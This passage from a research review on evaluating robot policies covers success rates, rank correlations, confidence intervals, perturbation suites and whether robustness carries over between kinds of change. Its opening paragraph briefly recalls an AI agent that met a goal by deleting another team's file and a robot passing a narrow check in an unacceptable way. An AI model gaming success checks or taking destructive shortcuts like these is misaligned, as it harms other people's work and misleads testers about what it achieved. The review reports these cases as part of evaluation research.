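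Of these findings, the cheating rates apply least to robots. A policy that receives camera images and outputs movements cannot look up a solution, and it leaves no written reasoning that would help a tester judge intent. Robots controlled by general reasoning models are closer to the software case, especially if the model can use tools or search for information. But most robots can reach the required result in an unacceptable way, much as the agent freed up space by deleting another team's file. An arm that clears a table by sweeping a glass onto the floor may pass a check that covers only the table, so a tester also has to look at how the robot succeeded.

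## How is a prediction about new conditions scored?

In many of the cases so far, an agent's success rate poorly predicted what it would do in a new situation. To find out whether other evidence does better, researchers need a way to measure predictive validity, which is how well an earlier measurement matches later behaviour in new conditions. Three kinds of prediction may be useful. Someone choosing between robots wants to know which policy will do better in the new conditions. An engineer planning more training wants to know which conditions will hurt a given policy most. Someone deciding whether to use a robot at all wants to know how often it will succeed.

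*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) treats the last two as separate problems. Its example is a grasping policy that succeeded in about 65% of rollouts in nominal conditions, meaning the standard, unmodified test. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. One might have expected the reverse, because the policy had trained on objects in many positions. Nobody could have predicted this from the nominal rate, which is the same 65% whichever condition is tested next. The nominal rate can be used to rank policies and to make a crude forecast of success elsewhere, but not to rank conditions.

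### Ranks, margins and rates

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a policy's predicted and actual rank, and none of the *n* policies are tied, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 when the rankings agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random orders. Pearson's correlation uses the success rates themselves. With *x* for a predicted rate, *y* for an actual one, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for their averages,

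*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Spearman's correlation penalises a forecast equally for ranking two policies in the wrong order whether their actual success rates are nearly equal or very different. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimplerEnv, therefore proposes the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in actual success rate between that policy and any other that the forecast ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these numbers over all policies, so lower is better. The average prediction error, which Majumdar and colleagues use, ignores order and averages the absolute difference between predicted and actual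 rates.

Suppose three policies turn out to succeed in 80%, 60% and 58% of rollouts in the new conditions. Here is how three forecasts would score:

| Forecast (%) | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 78 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 90, 70, 72 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 70, 75, 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 13.3 | 11.0 |

The second forecast swaps two policies that are 2 points apart, and the third swaps two that are 20 points apart. The first forecast is 20 points too high for every policy, and only the average error shows this. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) scores simulators by Spearman, Pearson and MMRV, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses the last two. Those measures suit a developer who wants to know which policy is better, which is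 the purpose Li, Hsu and colleagues intended. A buyer cannot use them to judge whether the best policy is good enough.

Researchers also often report how far success falls, but a success rate that starts low can't fall far. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of runs, where something in the scene changes during one run of each pair. SmolVLA's success rate fell the least overall, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the unchanged runs, and in 56.1% of those pairs it failed the changed run. MolmoAct2's success rate fell further, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but was still the highest of the 14 in the changed runs.

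SmolVLA's lost successes make up 14.6% of all its runs, which is more than MolmoAct2's drop of 13.4 points. So SmolVLA must also have succeeded in some changed runs after failing the unchanged ones. A policy that acts partly at random will produce some reversals even when nothing changes.

### The nominal score as a baseline

Developers nearly always have a nominal success rate, so other evidence is worth collecting only if it predicts better than that rate or improves the prediction when combined with it. Two published tables give an idea of how well the nominal success rate ranks policies. The correlations in this part are our own calculations from those tables.

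The first table is from Gerstenecker and colleagues, who ran seven learned driving policies on pairs of familiar and changed routes. They combine driving score and success rate into a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either part is low:

| Policy | Familiar routes | Rank | Changed routes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 1 | 64.8 | 2 |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 2 | 62.2 | 3 |
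| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 3 | 67.5 | 1 |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 4 | 61.5 | 4 |
| Orion | 52.5 | 5 | 48.5 | 5 |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 6 | 33.9 | 6 |
| TCP | 30.3 | 7 | 27.5 | 7 |

Three policies change rank, by 1, 1 and 2 places, so the sum of the squared rank differences, Σ*d*², is 6. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36/336, or about 0.89, for all seven policies, and 1 − 36/60, or 0.4, for the best four alone. A random order of four policies would score at least 0.4 with probability 9/24.

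The lower figure is also unreliable, because four policies are too few to measure a correlation. SimLingo and TransFuser++ are only 0.1 points apart on familiar routes, and if they swapped ranks there, the correlation for the best four would be 0.8. If the policies are ranked by success rate instead of harmonic mean, the correlation is exactly 0 for the best four and 0.82 for all seven.

The MMRV for all seven policies is only 1.9 points, because the policies misranked by familiar score performed similarly on the changed routes. Someone who picked PlanT 2.0 for its familiar score would have ended up 2.7 points below the best choice. But the familiar score overestimated every policy's score on the changed routes, by 11.2 points on average.

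In the second table, Fei and colleagues report standard LIBERO scores for ten robot-arm policies and their success rates under seven kinds of change. Averaging the seven rates gives each policy a single score for changed conditions, and the Spearman correlation between this score and the standard score is about 0.82. Again, the standard score predicted the policies' ranking much better than their success rates, which fell from an average of 90.6% under standard conditions to 52.1% under changed ones.

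Six of the ten policies scored between 94% and 98% on the standard test. In changed conditions, their averages ranged from 46.4% for UniVLA to 72.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, so the largest gap between them grew from 3.4 points to 26.5. Their rankings on the standard test and in changed conditions still had a correlation of 0.71, but three of the six are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, so the group doesn't amount to six independent cases.

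How well the standard score predicts success also depends on what changes. Across all ten policies, the standard score correlates at 0.95 with success when the instruction is reworded, 0.59 when the camera is moved and 0.49 when the starting pose is different. With only ten policies, the last two correlations could be due to chance. The high correlation for rewording fits the earlier finding that these policies make little use of the instruction, which would make the reworded test nearly a repeat of the standard one.

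Other evidence therefore has to beat a fairly strong baseline when the policies differ widely in quality. If a measurement of ten policies' internals correlated at 0.8 with their success in new conditions, the measurement might only reflect which policies were better overall.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) has a good way to check for this. It tests whether a policy's error on recorded data predicts its success on a real arm. More training demonstrations could both lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two might correlate even if the error contained no further information. The researchers simulate that case 5,000 times, giving every version of a policy the average success rate for its number of demonstrations, and check whether the real correlation stands out from the simulated ones. They also compare versions trained on the same number of demonstrations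 to see whether the error identifies the better one. Other researchers could do the same with the nominal success rate in place of the number of demonstrations.

### Why close scores predict less

The correlation is weaker among the best driving policies partly because their nominal scores span a narrow range, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose success in new conditions equals the nominal score minus a constant, plus a deviation that varies across policies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the nominal scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the Pearson correlation is 20/√(20² + 10²), or 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 2/√(2² + 10²), or 0.20. The relation between the two scores is the same in both cases, but in the second the deviations are much larger than the differences in nominal score.

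Anyone choosing between leading policies usually faces this situation. A policy that scores 95% on LIBERO will probably do better in a changed scene than one that scores 77%, but the difference between 95% and 97% is only a weak reason to prefer one policy over the other.

### Accuracy on the line

The largest studies of this question use classifiers rather than robots. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on data like their training data and on shifted data. It converted each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution reaches that cumulative share, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. Plotted this way, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on the ImageNet photographs and tested on a new set collected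 the same way, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.996). In the example closest to robotics, 39 models estimated the pose of household objects under changed lighting and textures, and *R*² was 0.975.

Accuracy is usually lower after the shift, so the line lies below the one where the two accuracies are equal. If a shift lowered every probit value by 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy would fall to 84% and one with 84% would fall to 50%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line. So in these datasets, a line fitted to a few models predicted another model's shifted accuracy well from its familiar accuracy.

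Miller and colleagues' result and D'Amour and colleagues' can both hold, even though standard scores barely predicted scores on pixelated pictures among D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from simple classical methods to modern networks, while the 50 copies scored almost identically on the standard test. With such an extreme restriction of range, the copies' standard scores varied too little to predict much.

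The pattern also failed to hold in some of Miller and colleagues' own tests. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Stronger data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced it substantially.

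Higher scores under familiar conditions can even go with lower scores under new ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases and warns that choosing models by their performance under familiar conditions, as many benchmarks recommend, can select the wrong ones. Earlier studies may have missed this because their new conditions differed only mildly from the familiar ones.

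*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) deliberately produced a negative correlation. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour gave a weak clue to the answer, and mislabelled some of the training examples. With few wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together, but with many, the models that did better on familiar data did worse when the colour clue was weaker. In satellite images, the reversal disappeared if training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels. The two-cup example is a simple case of this reversal, because always going left scores higher until the cups change sides.

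No comparable study exists for robots. Jiang and colleagues say one would need to train many policies on the same demonstrations, then rank them on both a benchmark and a representative set of real tasks. They consider this impractical because nobody has agreed on such a set and retraining every policy would cost too much. They also reject the cheaper option of checking whether different benchmarks agree, because developers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their policies to each. The evidence for robots is therefore mostly small tables like the two above.

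### How much can 50 rollouts show?

All these measures treat the success rates as known, but testers only estimate them. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts when no other red object was in view, and in 4 of 50 when one was.

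A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it about 95% of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, starts from the observed share *p* in *n* rollouts and uses *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives roughly 3% to 19% for 4 of 50 and 63% to 86% for 38 of 50. The two settings clearly differ, but the range for the second rate is more than 20 points wide.

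Vincent and colleagues calculate only a lower limit on the success rate, since a user mainly needs to know that a policy is good enough. With 95% confidence, the true success rates are at least 3.5% in the first setting and 64.1% in the second, so someone who needs 60% could accept the policy in the second setting. These limits are valid only if the tester fixes the number of rollouts in advance and the conditions stay constant. Stopping after a good run of results would invalidate them, and a change in light at sunset could too. Each limit applies only to the setting tested.

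Sampling error also limits how accurate a forecast can appear. Majumdar and colleagues forecast two policies' success rates under twelve changes and compared the forecasts with about 20 real rollouts per change. The average errors were 10 points for one policy and 19 for the other, which they describe as roughly within the noise expected from so few rollouts. But with 20 rollouts, noise would give a perfect forecast an average error of at most about 9 points, so it cannot explain all of the 19-point error.

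Simulation makes it practical to run more rollouts, but their outcomes can still vary by chance. Jiang and colleagues ran ten LIBERO tasks on two computers with different processors, keeping the policy, random seed and starting state the same. Tiny numerical differences appeared in all ten tasks. In five, the differences grew until they altered the camera images and the robot's actions, and sometimes the outcome.

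### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a policy fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* rollouts without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Fifty rollouts without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

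The rule explains a well-known figure for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher would take 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this result from *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to collect it.

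Fleets have grown since then. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which a new software release can change. For a rare situation such as a stopped school bus, *n* is the number of times the cars have encountered it. Thirty encounters without an error would not rule out a failure rate of one in ten, no matter how many miles the cars had driven in between.

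### Are the new records real?

A new policy often beats the previous best on LIBERO by less than a point. Jiang and colleagues checked whether published totals were enough to show that such gains were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gain so large would appear less than 5% of the time if the new policy were no better. The totals were enough for only 19.8% of the claimed gains on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so their scores are further apart and the gains are easier to prove.

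Most papers publish only an average, which is often not enough to tell whether a gain is significant. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 1,940 of 2,000 LIBERO rollouts and a new one in 1,956 from the same starting states. If the new policy solved everything the old one did and 16 more, the test statistic is about 16/√16 = 4, far above the threshold of 1.645. But the totals would be the same if the old policy failed from 60 starting states and the new one from 44 entirely different ones. The statistic would then be about 16/√104 = 1.57, and the gain would not be significant. A claim that failed the check may therefore still be true, and its developers could often resolve the uncertainty by publishing the result of every rollout.

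On physical robots, where testers can run few rollouts, Snyder and colleagues get more information from each one by scoring how much of the task a policy completes, usually out of six to eight steps. They stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one per policy, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(*r*new − *r*old), where the *r* values are progress scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 based only on earlier rollouts. They declare the new policy better if the evidence reaches 20. If ξ stays at 0.5 and the new policy always scores 0.8 to the old policy's 0.4, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so 17 pairs are enough. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers can therefore check the result after every pair, which would invalidate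 an ordinary significance test.

They applied this method to existing results for five simulated and five physical tasks. In simulation, it needed 598 rollouts, 70% fewer than the 2,000 in the original fixed-size test. The best method that uses only success and failure needed 1,280. On the physical robot, the new method needed 286 rollouts, compared with 500 in the original test and 376 for the best success-or-failure method. One simulated task, tipping out vegetables, took 38 rollouts per policy with progress scores and 154 without. No method reached a decision on two of the ten tasks.

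The savings depend partly on the size of the original test, and Snyder and colleagues call their choice of 50 physical rollouts per policy arbitrary. A policy that reliably gets most of the way through a task can also have higher average progress than one that finishes more often, so a tester who cares about finished tasks still has to count them.

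## Do tests under changed conditions predict failures under other changes?

A nominal success rate doesn't show which conditions will cause trouble for a policy, so the obvious next step is to run the policy under changed conditions. A perturbation suite repeats known tasks with controlled changes, such as a moved camera or a different object. It directly measures how the policy performs under those changes. A working robot will also encounter changes that nobody tested, so much of the suite's value depends on how well its results predict performance under those.

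### Building a suite

Developers first choose which factors to vary. THE COLOSSEUM (2024), one of the earlier suites that Fei and colleagues reviewed, automatically varied the layout, background, light and camera, but not the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction or the image noise. Their own suite, LIBERO-Plus, covers all seven. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two are static (in place before the robot starts), and the other 20 happen mid-task, for example when the target moves as the arm approaches or a camera cuts out.

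The size of each change is harder to choose, because the factors have no common unit. LIBERO-Plus shifts the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which is hard to compare with moving the camera by up to 75 degrees. If the camera limit had been 5 degrees, the camera might have been one of the mildest factors. Fei and colleagues' finding that policies are most vulnerable to camera and starting-pose changes therefore depends partly on the ranges they chose. Comparing policies on the same factor avoids this problem.

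Each changed run also needs an unchanged run of the same task, ideally from the same starting state. Otherwise, if the changed runs happen to use harder tasks, the extra failures can look like an effect of the change. Fail2Drive's paired routes follow this principle.

The task must still be possible after the change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* checked its 1,648 changed tasks in six rounds, each of which involved running π0.5 twice on every task and watching the recordings. In one mid-task change, an object blocks the place where the robot should put something down. On the Object suite, 16 of the 17 policies tested scored 0% under this change, which would normally suggest a broken test, but LingBot-VA scored 100%, so the tasks could still be completed.

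Developers may also discard tasks that are too easy. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 changed tasks and kept 10,030, removing those that most or all of their baseline policies had solved. This selection lowered the success rate from changed starting poses from 30.6% to 21.7% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites together. Selection makes differences between policies easier to see, but the score no longer estimates how often a policy would succeed in randomly drawn changed scenes.

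### Passing by ignoring the input

A policy that ignores an input passes every invariance test on that input, as the reworded instructions on LIBERO showed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides another example with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that has no wrist camera. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, this version succeeded in 65% of rollouts with shifted cameras, the best result of all 17 policies. The standard version, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 15%. Much of the gap is probably because some tasks shift the wrist camera, which cannot mislead a policy that doesn't have one. The standard version did far better on LIBERO-Plus, which moves only the external camera.

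All 42 changes in LIBERO-Pro2.0, including its two kinds of rewording, leave the goal the same. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 94.6% when the instruction was reworded before the task began. This is weak evidence that the policy understands instructions, because it relied so little on them in earlier tests.

But a change can preserve the goal and still require a different movement. If someone moves the cup, the robot should still lift it but has to reach somewhere else, so the test is directional for the movement. The suite's "condition" category consists mostly of such changes to objects' position and shape or the free space around them. All 17 policies did worse in this category than with changes to the surroundings or the objects' appearance, averaging 45% compared with 74%.

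The most thorough directional test for instructions is ManipScope, which replays the same starting state with different objects named. Li and colleagues tested ten policies on ten starting states in each of ten scenes. The policies followed every instruction in only 39 of these 1,000 cases, or 3.9%. Picking objects at random would have achieved 16%. With two candidate objects, for example, random picks satisfy both instructions a quarter of the time. In 68% of cases, the policy moved the same object first regardless of the instruction.

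These preferences make ordinary success rates hard to interpret. The policies usually preferred the smaller of two blocks, and they succeeded 77.0% of the time in the scene that asked for it. They succeeded only 1.2% of the time in a scene that asked for the block on a plate, which they did not prefer. G0.5 had the highest overall score on the benchmark, 40.4%, but it followed every instruction in only one of the benchmark's 100 states. LingBot-VA scored 38.3% overall and followed every instruction in 17.

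Lack of skill does not explain this. Nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70% of attempts on at least nine of the ten related training tasks. Li and colleagues also had a separate agent choose the object while the policy DM0.5 carried out the movement. With the agent choosing, the number of states in which DM0.5 followed every instruction rose from zero out of ten in each of three scenes to seven, six and three.

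The preferences seem to come from the demonstrations. In three training tasks, policies first moved the object that the scripted demonstrations always handled first. Li and colleagues had predicted this for one task, which used blocks of different sizes, before collecting the data. They did not retrain a policy on demonstrations with the order reversed, which would be the decisive test.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a directional test on a physical arm. The training demonstrations showed the arm turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, and the test instruction was to turn the banana. Three policies were almost perfect on the practised combinations, but two of them, π0.5 and OTTER, failed to transfer the skills reliably to the other object. The third, Tsagkas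 and colleagues' own policy, succeeded. It receives the object and the skill as separate inputs and uses the object's name to locate it in the image. The demonstrations covered so few combinations that the other two policies could fit them without learning to separate the object from the movement.

### Inside and outside the training range

A failure outside the training range may only reflect a lack of experience, so it matters where that range ends, and the boundary can be quite specific. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, two policies trained on LIBERO's Object suite received instructions naming a different object. When choosing between the two positions that had held targets in training, they went to the named object in 99–100% of runs. At other positions, one policy did so in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. The policies used the instruction mainly to choose between familiar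 destinations.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, built a suite that moves away from the training data in steps. People steered a simulated arm in virtual reality to record 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks, and the researchers trained five policies on them. The tests then add one group of changes at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

| Level | What it adds | Average success (%) | π0.5 (%) | Share of the previous level's successes lost (%) |
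|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 39.4 | 65.2 | |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6 | 53.2 | 25 |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 17.0 | 36.0 | 43 |
| 4 | Different colours, textures, sizes and unfamiliar objects | 11.5 | 24.1 | 32 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2 | 18.0 | 28 |

We calculated the last column from the averages. Wang and colleagues call the final drop, of 3.3 points, modest. But the policies had few successes left by level 4, and rewording eliminated a larger share of the remaining successes than the larger shifts in position had at level 2.

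The low score at level 1 could have causes other than learned shortcuts. The policies had about four demonstrations per task, and the time limit was only 1.1 times the average time a person took when steering the arm. Success improved as the researchers relaxed the limit, then levelled off once the limit reached about 1.3 times the human average. They attribute the remaining failures to problems other than speed.

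Each level includes all the earlier changes, so the ranking of policies would stay fairly stable even if how well a policy copes with one kind of change were unrelated to how well it copes with another. Measuring whether they are related requires separate scores for each kind of change.

### One kind of robustness and another

Fei and colleagues published such scores for ten policies. Here are the policies' ranks with a moved camera and with a changed starting pose:

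| Policy | Camera rank | Starting-pose rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| π0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| UniVLA | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Nora | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| OpenVLA | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| WorldVLA | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 150, so we calculate a Spearman correlation of 1 − 900/990, or about 0.09. How well a policy handled a moved camera barely predicted how well it handled a new starting pose.

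With only ten policies, the correlation is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7. Four of the policies are also versions of OpenVLA-OFT, including RIPT-VLA, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. Keeping only the standard version of these four leaves seven policies and a correlation of 0.04.

Some other pairs of changes in the same table are much more closely related. These are also our calculations:

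| Pair of changes | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Light and image noise | 0.82 |
| Camera and light | 0.79 |
| Camera and image noise | 0.75 |
| Starting pose and wording | 0.59 |
| Starting pose and background | 0.55 |
| Starting pose and layout | 0.20 |
| Starting pose and light | 0.09 |
| Starting pose and image noise | −0.18 |

Changes in camera, light and noise all alter the picture, and a wrist camera seems to help with all three. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. The high correlations may therefore partly reflect which policies have a wrist camera. A wrist camera would not help much when the arm starts in an unfamiliar position and has to find a new path.

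Across the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, scores under static camera changes and scores under changed starting poses have a correlation of −0.24, which is also compatible with no relationship. Policies may not even rank the same way under the same kind of change in two suites. For the eight policies in both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro2.0, the correlation between camera scores in the two suites is −0.69. Half of the eight are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and the suites shift different cameras, so the exact figure means little. But a policy that is robust to camera changes in one suite can't be assumed to be robust to them in another.

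A policy that does well under one change can do poorly under another. When an obstacle restricted the path from the start, LingBot-VA succeeded in 89% of rollouts and the next-best policy in 26%. But LingBot-VA came last, with 12%, when the test changed the fit between an object and the opening it had to go into.

On LIBERO-PRO, as described earlier, π0.5 does better with swapped objects than with a changed task. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for LangForce, a policy that succeeded in 7% of rollouts when objects swapped places and 21% when the instruction named a different object. LangForce's training strengthens the link between instruction and action, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this makes it neglect visual information it needs when the layout changes. Their own policy, which first learned movements without instructions and then learned to use language,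 did better than LangForce on both tests, reaching 27% on the first and 28% on the second.

Predictions improve when scores are averaged over many changes. Across the 17 policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0, average success under static changes has a correlation of 0.91 with average success under mid-task changes. But the nominal success rate, measured on unchanged tasks, predicts it just as well, with a correlation of 0.93. For ranking policies under mid-task changes, the 22 kinds of static test were therefore no better than the ordinary test.

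The static tests do add something when combined with the nominal rate. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measurements agree after removing what both share with a third. The nominal and static rankings have a correlation of 0.77, so the partial correlation between static and mid-task rankings is

(0.91 − 0.93 × 0.77) / √((1 − 0.93²)(1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.8.

So policies that did better under static changes than their nominal scores suggested also tended to do better under mid-task changes. This is the best evidence here that a perturbation suite can predict performance beyond its own tests. But it is a favourable case, because both sets of scores come from the same eight tasks, seven kinds of change appear in both static and mid-task form, and six of the policies are OpenVLA or its descendants.

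The averages also hide how much the timing of a change can matter. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the place to put an object was moved before the task, but in 29.2% when it was moved during the task. One possible reason is that policies usually plan several actions and look again only after completing them. But looking more often did little to help in a test of five policies and five mid-task changes. Average success was 21.6% when policies completed the whole planned sequence before looking again, 24.1% when they looked halfway through, and 19.2% when they looked after an eighth of it.

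### Two changes at once

Real conditions rarely differ in only one way, so Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Imagine running all four conditions equally often and keeping only the successes. Their measure is the covariance between the two changes among those successes:

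Δ = *P*(both | success) − *P*(first | success) · *P*(second | success),

where "first" and "second" include the runs with both. Writing out the probabilities gives

Δ = (*s*₀₀*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / (*s*₀₀ + *s*₁₀ + *s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)².

This value is zero if the second change removes the same share of successes whether or not the first is present, and negative if it removes a larger share when the first is present.

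For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If we take its standard score of 97.1% as *s*₀₀, the two changes together should give a success rate of 85.8 × 57.3/97.1, or about 51%. The actual rate was 37.7%, which makes Δ about −0.016.

Fei and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of six factors, leaving out wording, and ran each pair 2,000 times. The departure from independence was significant at the 5% level in 12 pairs, but only five would pass a threshold adjusted for 15 comparisons. By our calculation, however, all 15 pairs fell short of the rate expected under independence, by 6.6 points on average, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. These results come from a single policy, and others may behave differently.

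They attribute the extra failures to entangled internal representations. A simpler explanation is that each change uses up some of the policy's margin for error. If a grasp works as long as the hand is within 2 centimetres of the right place, it can tolerate a 1.5-centimetre error from either change alone but perhaps not from both together. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. In either case, multiplying the losses from single changes gives a forecast that is too optimistic.

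LIBERO-Pro2.0 reports much larger drops for some combinations of changes. Changing the fit between an object and its opening left five policies with success rates between 70% and 88%, and changing an object's colour left them between 87% and 99%. With both changes, all five fell to between 9% and 13%. A fault in the test may explain these low rates. The suite uses eight tasks, and one success in eight is 12.5%, so rates this low would be expected if seven of the tasks had become impossible. People checked 1,648 tasks, but each contained only a single change. Someone would have to check the combinations too before attributing the drop to the policies.

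### Better strategies or fitted training?

Even the best policies still fail often on these tests. In LIBERO-Pro2.0 (October 2026), MolmoAct2 had the best average under static changes, 71.2%, and LingBot-VA had the best under mid-task changes, 81.8%. Both score above 97% on the unchanged tasks. On ManipScope (November 2026), no policy averaged more than about 40%. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra reached 76% on a smaller set of runs, but it took about 12 minutes per attempt.

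Training on varied scenes can raise such scores quickly. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on their own varied data, its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The model may have learned a better strategy, such as finding objects relative to the gripper, or only how to handle the particular changes in the suite.

The training data favour the second explanation for much of the gain. Fei and colleagues replayed the original LIBERO movements in scenes that looked different, with camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the test. They did not vary the starting pose, which would explain why success improved much less with a new starting pose than with a moved camera. But the 9-point gain with a new pose is too large to be sampling error over 1,550 tasks, so some of the improvement carried over to a kind of change missing from the training data.

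LIBERO-Pro2.0 also tests this policy and was developed separately, so it provides a more independent check. The extra training brought no overall benefit. The policy succeeded in 59.2% of rollouts under static changes and 63.8% under mid-task changes, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the jointly trained version without the LIBERO-Plus data. Even with shifted cameras it did no better, succeeding in 10% of rollouts compared with 14%. Its success rate was about 6 points higher, however, when the lighting and colours of the scene changed.

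Wang and colleagues report an even starker result, but it is less informative. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.9% at the first level of LIBERO-X when trained on LIBERO-Plus data and 29.0% when trained on LIBERO-X's own demonstrations. They conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data. But only the LIBERO-X demonstrations included scenes like those in the test, so familiarity could account for much of the difference.

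LIBERO-Pro2.0 also trained a policy on changed scenes. It gave π0.5 ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, covering five kinds of change, and tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from scenes with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With shifted cameras, success reached only 20.8%. The policy learned a way around obstacles that worked in new tasks, but this test doesn't show whether it would also cope better with a kind of change missing from its training.

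To test whether training on changed conditions improves a policy's strategy or only fits it to the published changes, researchers could train the policy on all but one kind of change, test it on the missing kind, and repeat this for every kind. They would also need to give another copy of the policy the same amount of extra training on unchanged scenes, since more practice alone might help. If the policy's strategy had improved, the gains should also appear on the missing kind and fade gradually as changes grow beyond the training range. A policy fitted to the published changes would probably improve sharply within that range and hardly at all outside it.

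The tests would have to include directional ones, in which a change to the instruction should change what the policy does, because training on reworded instructions that never change the goal can teach a policy to ignore the words.

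## Can a policy's internals reveal its strategy before it fails?

A perturbation suite covers only the changes that someone thought to test. If engineers could find the rule a policy follows, they could work out what it would do under other changes. In a mechanistic check, researchers look for such rules in the policy's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. They either examine the activations or change them and observe the effect on its behaviour.

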